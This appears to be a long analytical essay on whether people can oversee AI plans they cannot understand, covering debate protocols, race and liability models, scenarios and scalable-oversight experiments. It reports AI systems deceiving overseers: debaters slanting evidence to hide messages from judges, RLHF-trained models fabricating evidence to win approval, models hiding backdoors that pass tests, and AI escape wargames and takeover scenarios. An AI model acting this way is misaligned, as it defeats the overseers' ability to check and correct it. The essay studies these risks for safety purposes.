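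Soundness does not require stability, so a false argument loses on average even if it is fragile. But a fragile true argument may lose too. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but this is a serious restriction for the grid operator. Suppose all 40,000 steps of the plan are essential, and Alice defends it by repeatedly halving it. Then ρ is 2 and there are 16 levels, so training might need on the order of 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) debates to get a useful signal. Bob would do about as well by challenging halves at random. The protocol is much better suited to conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

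The guarantee also applies to averages over many questions, whereas the country rebuilds its grid once. The theorem establishes that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof constructs him using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

### Judges who make mistakes

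Even if a suitable Bob exists, training still has to produce him. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this training in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions. For each question, one debater proposes an answer, the debaters exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answers, and at the start they know only that the judge's decision rule belongs to a given set.

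Lechner and colleagues prove that on some problems debaters cannot learn the right answers if each tries to win, but can learn them with a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate. This complicates the case for debate, because in the ledger example the rivalry between Alice and Bob protected the judge.

They also examine what happens when the judge is sometimes wrong. For any constant *d* above 1, they construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the answers, *k* false answers lead to about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. The construction rules out a general guarantee that a small error rate in judging leads to a small error rate in the trained system. Because it is a worst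 case, it does not show that a typical judge's errors would do this much damage.

In the same paper, Lechner and colleagues think an AI system's advantage is likely to come more from facts about the world that people have not learned than from extra computing power, the usual explanation. A judge who can confirm an addition in a ledger may have no quick way to confirm what an AI system has learned about how old transformers fail.

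*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) builds human error into the procedure. In its example, an organiser questions a language model about a conference schedule that the model claims has no conflicts. She first lists all the requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. In each round she draws one at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule breaks at least one of the *J* requirements, a correct check has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding a violation, whatever the model says.

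Let *q* be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* a lower limit on the chance that the organiser performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1, divides it by 1 − *c*(1 − *q*) after each pass, and rejects the claim at the first failure. If she accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, the chance that she ever accepts a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to her questions.

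A true claim must also survive all these checks. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the organiser has time for enough rounds, the chance that she accepts a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that she checks correctly. This guarantee can be very weak. With 100 requirements, 99% accurate checking and a δ of 5%, she needs 302 passes. Even if the model always answers adequately, the theorem then guarantees only about a 5% chance that she accepts a perfect schedule.

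A more powerful test requires far fewer passes. If each check would catch a false claim half the time, five passes would be enough, and a true claim would have at least a 95% chance of acceptance. Mathematicians have such a test for the product of two large tables of numbers, but there is no obvious equivalent for a power grid. The theorems also require a claim that is definitely true or false, and someone has to justify the values of *q* and *c*. The simulations that accompany the theory used a second language model in place of the human, so they did not measure how accurately people check.

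### True evidence with a slant

A judge can also reach the right verdict but be misled about something else. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) consider a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance. The judge finds that the bridge is unsafe and also forms an opinion about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

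Holland and colleagues model a debater who reports a probability at each of *T* steps and an opponent who can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. To hide a message, the debater shifts each report by a small amount Δ, in a direction that depends on the message. They prove that if Δ is below a certain threshold, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.5 percentage points of its reference value. The information that the transcript carries about the message grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until it reaches a limit. A debater who halves the shift can therefore compensate with four times as many steps, and a 40,000-step plan has many steps to use.

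The result about hidden information assumes that no step is nearly certain either way, that small errors in the steps have a limited effect on the answer, and that the judge starts out unsure about the hidden information. It measures what someone could infer from the transcript, which may be more than a human judge would notice or believe.

Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent challenge not only an error in a single step but also a persistent lean across a window of steps. Under their conditions, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose lean is large enough to detect within the window wins at most once in 150 debates. A longer window makes smaller leans detectable but gives the judge more to audit.

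### What the specification leaves out

A proof needs a claim with a definite meaning, such as "the ledger adds up to £50,000,000" or "no speaker has two sessions at once". "This plan is good for us" is too vague to prove, so the engineers would have to replace it with a specification, a list of exact conditions such as a limit on cost and two independent supplies for every hospital. The list would have to be complete, because a certificate covers only what it states. To write a complete list for a 40,000-step plan, the engineers would have to anticipate the ways it could harm people, which takes much of the understanding they lack.

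*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) calls translating ordinary requirements into formal ones a critical bottleneck. In its system, a language model breaks a request into small facts and exact rules, and a conventional program checks whether the facts satisfy the rules. In one example, an AI agent must book a trip to Paris on a budget of $800, with the hotel booking starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight and a hotel for $750, but the hotel booking starts a day too early, and the program catches the mistake. The program would have approved a dirty hotel with the right dates, because no rule covered cleanliness. It would also have approved the wrong dates if the language model had misread them.

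Theories of debate do without a complete specification by leaving some questions to people. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), like much of this work, represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question in a set format. The debaters can settle a large question by reducing it to a few small ones for the oracle. But the theorems treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. In practice, an engineer might agree, district by district, that two-hour power cuts in January are tolerable, and never consider whether the whole country should have them.

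Nobody can look up the answers to some of the small questions. Irving and colleagues observed that two debaters cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The judge could read the ledger entry, but he cannot look up winter demand twenty years from now. A debate can expose a bad forecast if evidence against it already exists, but the judge still has to approve the plan before he can find out whether the forecast was right.

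### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people take the wrong lesson from NP. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so examples from it cannot show that checking is easy in general. His counterexample is the task of producing a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can check, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

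But nobody has to accept an arbitrary candidate. A customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't clearly do so. The program's author usually knows why it stops and can supply the reason, just as someone who has multiplied two primes can supply the primes. The customer then needs to check only the reason. This is a strong reply when the producer has a reason to give, but a system that learned from results which plans score well may not have one in a form that people could check.

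For a fixed question, if any valid kind of proof is allowed, checking an answer cannot be harder than finding it, because the checker could ignore the proof and solve the problem. This is correct, but it doesn't help engineers who could not solve it themselves.

Sceptics answer that the real difficulty is an adversary, who can write a program that appears to stop for an obvious reason but contains a trick that keeps it running. The adversary has to hide only one flaw, while the checker has to consider every input. More optimistic writers respond that a second AI system could search for the trick, and that a security hole is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. They are probably right about most security holes in ordinary software. But confirming the flaws a critic reports does not show that there are no others. If the critic reports nothing, that is good evidence that there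 are no flaws only if it would probably have found one, and with obfuscated arguments it would not.

Wentworth later suggested in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that this disagreement explains much of the difference between his outlook and Christiano's. If checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate work they could not do themselves. He looked at ordinary goods in his house to judge whether they can. One response is that a refrigerator's hidden defects are a reason not to buy it only if the buyer could build a better one more easily than notice the defects.

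That is a sensible test for someone deciding whether to build or buy, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to approve a plan that could black out a country, because checking can be much easier than planning and still miss the step that causes the blackout. The grid operator can send the plan back and ask for one made of parts that its engineers can check. The resulting grid would probably be simpler and less efficient, and whether the operator could accept that would depend partly on what its rivals were willing to approve.

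## Models of competition and the cost of waiting to understand

A grid operator with no competitor in its territory can keep asking questions about a plan for as long as the old grid keeps working. Most firms, and states with military rivals, have less freedom to wait. Whether they can reasonably wait depends on how the cost of waiting, meaning what an actor loses by delaying a plan until humans understand it, compares with the harm the delay would prevent.

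### Six months' delay

Suppose an AI system gives a chemicals firm a plan that would earn £10 million a month. The firm's staff need six months to understand it, so waiting would cost £60 million. The plan has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and understanding it first would halve that chance. These figures are invented to illustrate what the decision depends on.

If a disaster would cost the firm £2 billion, which is everything it owns, waiting saves it £10 million on average. Waiting also means giving up £60 million, so the firm goes ahead. But if the same disaster would cost society £100 billion, waiting saves society £500 million on average, and society would be better off if the firm waited. Even with no competitors, the firm goes ahead because other people would suffer most of the damage.

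More generally, let *b* be the monthly earnings, *T* the months of delay, *p* the chance of disaster, *r* the share of that chance that understanding removes, and *L* the loss. Waiting is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *L* exceeds *b* × *T*. With the figures above, waiting is worthwhile once *L* is more than £12 billion. The firm would therefore wait if it had to pay more than 12% of the damage to society, but it pays only 2%.

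Society, too, should sometimes go ahead without waiting. If the plan were for a cheap new drug, patients might gain far more from it than the firm would. If the plan were worth £90 million a month to everyone together, a six-month delay would cost society £540 million, enough to justify going ahead.

### A rival with the same plan

Now suppose that a rival has received the same plan, and that if one firm goes ahead while the other waits, customers worth £140 million switch to the one that moved first. Waiting then costs the firm £200 million whatever the rival does. The firm gives up six months' earnings, and it either loses customers to a rival that goes ahead or misses the chance to take customers from a rival that waits.

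| Share of the damage that the firm would pay | Without a rival | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 12% | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 12% to 40% | Waits | Goes ahead |
| More than 40% | Waits | Waits |

The rival changes the decision only if the share is between 12% and 40%. At 25%, for example, waiting saves each firm £125 million in expected damage. Compared with both firms waiting, a firm gains £75 million if it alone goes ahead, loses £140 million if only its rival does, and loses £65 million if both do. Each firm is therefore better off going ahead whatever its rival does, so both go ahead and each loses £65 million.

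At the original 2%, the firms have no reason to agree to wait, because each expects to gain £50 million if both go ahead. If a government ended the competition without changing liability, the remaining firm would still go ahead.

The length of the delay and the size of the risk matter as well. If customers leave at a steady rate and understanding still halves the risk, the decision changes at these points:

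| The firm's position | Longest wait worth having at a 1% risk | Smallest risk that justifies waiting six months |
|---|---|---|
| Pays £2 billion, no rival | 1 month | 6% |
| Pays £2 billion, rival goes ahead | 9 days | 20% |
| Pays £100 billion, no rival | 50 months | 0.12% |
| Pays £100 billion, rival goes ahead | 15 months | 0.4% |

The analysis so far treats understanding the plan as the only protection, but a firm may run quick checks even when competition makes it unwilling to wait until it understands the plan. Suppose a two-week simulator test would reduce the chance of disaster by 0.3 percentage points without anyone understanding the plan. Without a rival, the test would cost the firm £5 million. If the firm had to pay only 2% of the damage from a disaster, the test would save it an expected £6 million, so it would run the test. With a rival taking customers, the test would cost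 about £17 million, and the firm would run it only if it had to pay at least 6% of the damage. That is still much less than the 40% needed to make it wait until it understood the plan.

The calculation also assumes that the firm will understand the plan after six months. If nobody will ever understand it, waiting achieves nothing, and the firm has to choose between acting on the plan and rejecting it for good.

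### A race to be first

A race can be dangerous even if the racers would suffer the disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

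Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting an equally careful rival win, is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and the cut then adds ε to the risk, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and no team can then do better by changing its safety alone. If μ/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses total safety.

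A high μ means that skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping. With a μ of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

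More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With a μ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by the effect of information. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If the teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the team in second place, and its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Sharing information can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. For two teams with a μ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, sharing lowers the risk from 56%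 to 42%.

This result weakens the case for AI companies publishing their progress. But it concerns what teams know about each other's capability, while an agreement to be careful requires information about their precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can hinder the trust such an agreement needs.

If safety in the model stands for time spent understanding a plan, the model supports the claim that rivals will not wait, but only under restrictive conditions: there is a single prize, every bit of safety reduces progress by the same amount, and nobody regulates the race. In a discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, one reader objected that a team may need some safety for its AI to be effective, and suggested adding a government regulator. The model describes a race for a decisive weapon better than it describes the chemicals market, where both firms can keep selling for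 years and the firm that is slower this year may be ahead the next.

### Why the cost might grow

Some writers expect AI to make waiting a steadily greater disadvantage. Cotra and Piper discussed this on their blog, *Planned Obsolescence*, which Cotra wrote in *What we're doing here* was meant for thinking ahead to a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. They use the term "obsolescence regime" for a world in which people have to rely on AI decisions to stay competitive. In that world, a company that insisted on human managers would lose to companies run by AI, and an army with human generals would lose to an army without them.

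The speed of AI research is one reason to expect this. According to Cotra and Piper in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a laboratory that could fully replace its human employees with AI could multiply its workforce by 100,000. If those AI workers did AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. A rival that took six months to understand one plan would miss more than half of that period.

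*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, works through such a case. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to do AI research. By the summer of 2027, most of its human researchers can no longer contribute usefully. They wake each morning to another week's worth of progress, and some do harm by micromanaging. By the autumn, the company is running hundreds of thousands of copies of a newer system and makes about a year's progress in algorithms every week.

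OpenBrain then finds evidence that this system is misaligned. A Chinese competitor is about two months behind, and a committee must decide whether to continue. In one ending, the company continues, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it goes back to systems whose reasoning people can follow. At a rate of one year of progress per week, a company that stopped for six months would give its rival time to do 26 years' worth of research. But a company with a two-month lead could stop for a few weeks and still be ahead, much as the leading team in the race model can use its lead to work on safety.

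A scenario can show how staff might lose track of the research but not how likely that is. Kokotajlo has also revised his forecast since *AI 2027*, and his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes the same loss of understanding across a whole economy. At first, people more or less understand the new AI-designed factories. Later they can no longer say why one robot design is better than another, so they judge by results, such as Amazon paying its shareholders and American cities surviving war games. When an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, the adviser's developers train the next one to avoid anything that people would later recognise as fraud.

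At this stage people could still shut the automated economy down while experts worked out what was going on. But a country that did so alone would be "resigning [itself] to military irrelevance", and its AI systems can forecast well what would happen if China didn't stop too. The United States adopts some new safety rules, but only those that don't significantly reduce its competitiveness. Eventually people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones, so stopping to investigate would achieve little even without the military risk.

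Christiano did not think this story was the most likely one. In it, alignment is somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also thought the story depended heavily on speed. It takes about three years to get from a "kind-of-weird" world to the end, which felt a bit fast to him. He guessed the transition would really take between 3 and 30 years, and thought a much slower one would be significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems.

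### When every AI system is loyal

In Christiano's story, people rely on AI systems that do not deserve it, because the systems care about what the sensors report. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the outcome could be bad even if the systems deserved that reliance. On the 80,000 Hours podcast he defended *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Jan Kulveit and others. Its thesis is that civilisation could head towards outcomes nobody wants even if people aligned AI systems to particular individuals or groups. If that is right, showing that each system faithfully serves its user would not make deference safe for humanity as a whole.

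Duvenaud argued that competition would make human involvement look irresponsible, even if everyone loved humans and wanted to keep them in charge. Once machines are better surgeons than people, a hospital that puts a human surgeon in charge is risking the patient's life. He compared it to letting a child do the surgery on Take Your Kid to Work Day.

Governments would face similar pressure. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three hundred years because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. If AI does the work, states lose that reason to treat their citizens well, and a state that still lets them take a meaningful part in government would probably be at a disadvantage.

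Economists object that there would always be something worth paying people to do at some wage. Duvenaud agreed in principle but replied that employing unreliable humans might be more trouble than it was worth. He pointed out that firms do not hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and that the law forbids it.

A loyal AI adviser could also warn people that they were losing control, which Duvenaud called "the biggest reason for hope". He gave two reasons this might not be enough. Governments might not let citizens have AI that was fully loyal to its users, since it could help them organise against the government. People can also fail to coordinate even when they all see a disaster coming, as with the First World War. Better advice would make coordination easier, but AI would also increase competitive pressures, and Duvenaud thought it was not at all clear which effect would be stronger.

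He also mentioned companies that become more bureaucratic even though everyone can see it happening. This is a good example of a failure to coordinate, but it counts against his claim about competition. If competition reliably removed whatever slows a company down, so many companies would not stay bureaucratic. Human review that delays decisions might also survive, at least where competitive pressure is no greater than it is now.

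### Slow adoption and the value of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which can happen only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) draws a similar distinction in the debate about jobs, where the alarmed view is right only if AI becomes capable and employers adopt it rapidly.

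If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, six months is a short delay, because the rival will need years to reorganise around its own AI system. Their argument is weaker if we assume superintelligence, because AI could speed up its own adoption by doing the work that Christiano expected AI to automate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think control is commercially valuable. In their view, an AI system nobody can control properly will make too many mistakes to be worth using, so they expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. The chemicals firm may therefore profit from understanding its plan. If staff who understood it could raise earnings from £10 million to £12 million a month, the firm would recover the £60 million cost of waiting in 30 months, without a change in the law.

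This works well for faults that occur often. Customers soon notice a product that keeps breaking, and Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where companies with weaker safety records have done worse in the market. It works less well for rare disasters. If a hundred firms went ahead with separate plans that each had a 1% chance of disaster, about 99 would never have one. They would earn £60 million more than firms that waited, and investors might mistake that for good management.

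Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation as well as the market. They accept that companies in many industries have competed by cutting safety because they could pass the costs on to others, and argue that regulation ended such races by making the companies bear those costs. However, they leave military AI out of their analysis, and Christiano's story depends most on military competition.

### Liability, insurance and agreements

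Making firms pay for more of the damage would change the answer in the chemicals example. The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes treating the creation and operation of advanced AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Those responsible would then be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for the harm even if nobody could show that they had been careless. Under a rule based on carelessness, a victim could hardly prove that a firm should have rejected a step that no expert understands. Such a rule might even encourage firms to defer to their AI systems, because if most firms did so, a court could decide that a firm was careless when its engineer overruled the machine.

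Liability cannot make the chemicals firm pay for £100 billion of damage, because the firm owns only £2 billion. The state could require it to insure against the full damage. At fair prices, the insurance would cost £1 billion if the firm went ahead at once and £500 million if it waited. The £500 million saving is more than the £200 million that waiting costs when there is a rival. But the insurer has to know that understanding the plan halves the risk, and if the plan is unprecedented, it has no past cases to learn this from. If it charges the same premium either way, the firm has no reason to wait. A large enough disaster would also bankrupt the insurer.

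A victim must also know whom to sue. The legal article *How to Count AIs* argues that this will be unusually hard because AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge. Anyone harmed by several interacting systems might not be able to tell which one caused the damage.

Courts can do little about rival states, which would have to agree to wait. In the chemicals example, an agreement helps if each side would wait if the other did. *Is it time for a pause?* (Piper, 2023) said that the most important thing was to pause when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans entirely obsolete. But Piper had doubts about an open letter calling for an immediate six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI was perhaps the only company able to train such a model. Its competitors could use the six months to catch up, and OpenAI might then feel more pressure to rush. She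 preferred a policy that burdened everyone.

A reader commenting on Piper's essay quoted Matthew Barnett's argument that a ban on large training runs could make AI more dangerous later. Companies could train much larger models as soon as the ban ended, so capabilities might jump suddenly. If so, waiting creates a new risk that has to be weighed against the harm it prevents.

People worried about extinction from AI used to dismiss the idea of slowing it down, according to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. That has changed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040 and replacing the race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. Kokotajlo thinks the world economy might double every year even then, 80,000 Hours reports, so waiting would not mean giving up most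 of what AI offers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety work takes time even if AI systems do most of it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts that voluntary action by companies will not be enough and also calls for government rules that bind everyone.

Such rules would mostly control how fast companies develop stronger AI. *Keep the Future Human*, for example, proposes an international agency that sets limits on computation, which would be legally binding in every country that signed the agreement. These limits would delay stronger systems and reduce what rivals gain from rushing. But a company could still act at once on a plan it didn't understand if the plan came from a system within the limits.

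## Experiments in which weaker judges supervise stronger systems

A firm that won't wait six months to understand a plan may still run a quick check, so it matters how often such checks work. Researchers cannot yet test these checks on a superintelligent planner, so they imitate the gap in ability on a small scale. Some ask people to judge work in a field they don't know. Others show a text to an adviser but hide it from the judge, or have a weaker AI model judge a stronger one. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often the judge finds them.

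### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed the basic design in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tested it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They call it sandwiching, because the model's ability at a task lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has read far more research than any one doctor, along with a lot of outdated and debunked material.

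Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. They used questions with known answers, so they needed no experts, and participants could only chat with the model. One group answered specialist exam questions. Another had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story from the QuALITY dataset, although such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

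Only five people worked on each task in the trial, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the best performer from each group. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% without help, while the other four averaged 57%. On the stories, the figures were 89% and 49%. Excluding them makes sense, because someone who outperforms the model is not a non-expert. But one in five of the people hired as non-experts could already beat the model, so the gap between the judges and the model was narrow.

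The long-term aim of sandwiching is to find methods that work on the first attempt, without anyone to grade the results. The grid operator would need such a method.

### Debate against a single adviser

Several teams have compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask questions. In many of these trials, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees will be right half the time.

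*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earliest trials, run in 2022 with human debaters and human judges, found no significant gain in accuracy from one or two rounds of argument about QuALITY stories.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, reported a clearer benefit from debate. The debaters could read a story that the judges could not. When people did the arguing, judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The better half of the judges were right in at least 90% of the human debates.

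When AI systems argued, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. Judges did better with an AI consultant than with a human one, partly because the AI was much less convincing when it argued for the wrong answer, and a better AI system would remove that advantage.

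Two trials from 2024, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, suggest why the results vary. Akbir Khan and colleagues again hid the story from the judges. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the truthful side more. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then gave weak AI judges tasks they could see in full, including problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

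*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate also helps less on QuALITY when the judge can see the passage, so some of the benefit seems to come from debaters fetching evidence rather than from better checking. Debate may therefore help the grid operator's engineers less, since they can already see all 40,000 steps.

### Critics and weak teachers

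Critiques are a simpler form of help. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques written by an AI model helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. The model also reported flaws that did not exist. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was harder to critique, so this result alone does not show whether checking gets easier or harder as models improve.

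Splitting the work into small pieces has been less successful. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. Forty engineers who each check a thousand steps of the grid plan could expect similar trouble.

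Collin Burns and colleagues (2023) studied a different question, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a strong model on labels produced by a weaker model. If the strong model simply copied the labels, it would learn the weaker model's mistakes, but they found that weak supervision could still bring out the strong model's abilities. The hope is that a capable model can already do the task and needs only an imperfect indication of what people want. However, this is a training method, and it does not show the operator whether a particular plan is sound.

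In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write solutions that a small model could verify and found that people working under time pressure could check these solutions more easily too. Elasky and colleagues point out that this training is designed to produce legible reasoning rather than true conclusions.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Most of these trials used advisers that had not been trained to win the judge's approval. Outcome-based training would teach them to seek it if a human judge gave the scores. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how such training affects the judge. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program learns to imitate people's ratings and then scores the model during training.

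For the story questions, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right and could look at the story. For the programming tasks, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and what training rewarded | Wrong judgments before | Wrong judgments after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
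|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, answers like those people prefer in general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, arguments like those that convinced earlier judges | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs that pass the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the answers became hardly any more accurate. In their explanations, the trained models picked evidence selectively or made it up. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models in this study.

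Part of this evidence is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that during training the model saw only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of stories that average about 5,000. In roughly 87% of cases, the shortened text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The program that scored the answers did not see the story. Under these conditions, a model cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can improve its score only by making its answers sound correct.

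Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general human preferences as the reward. They used a newer model and gave both the model and the scoring program the text they needed. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model had learned to exploit the scoring program. When they cut the text again, the newer model learned very little but still did not raise its score at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human study or retrain a model on either of the other two tasks. The original team replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

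The critique doesn't undermine Wen's finding that people accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. But it makes the experiment weak evidence that ordinary training produces such models, at least for the story questions. The programming result is less affected, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too.

The flaw also makes the scorer much like an operator who cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. But a superintelligent planner would have the information that Wen's model lacked and could often raise its score by being right.

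### How success falls as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the size of the gap. They treated it as a game between a guard and a usually stronger opponent who tries to get past the guard. Language models played both sides in four games:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to work out which of the players is secretly killing them.
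- **Debate.** The judge is the guard, and the two debaters are its opponents.
- **Backdoor Code.** One model hides a flaw in a program that still passes its usual tests, and another inspects the program.
- **Wargames.** An AI system at a fictional company tries to escape during five simulated months, and a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides who won.

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as a guard and as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess. If the guard's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the guard wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). When the ratings are equal, each side wins half the time, and a guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven.

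They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap in these general ratings means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attackers more than the guards. More capable attackers planted working flaws more often, but they did not hide their flaws any better.

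People could sometimes oversee a much stronger model in stages, using a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, then using that one to check the next, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the first guard would beat the final opponent half the time. If an intermediate model split this into two smaller contests, with a 200-point advantage for the guard in each, the guard would win each one 76% of the time and both 58% of the time. With three contests and a 267-point advantage in each, the chance of winning them all would drop slightly, to 56%. If the game favours the opponent strongly enough, extra stages don't help.

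For a gap of 400 points in general capability and the best number of stages, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. All four rates fall further as the system being overseen gets stronger.

These estimates are rough and assume that the straight lines fitted to the ratings continue for stronger models. In the Backdoor Code games the models played, even the strongest attackers did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest guards, and the backdoors were often obvious to humans. The opponents were also following instructions to deceive, and deception learned in training may differ.

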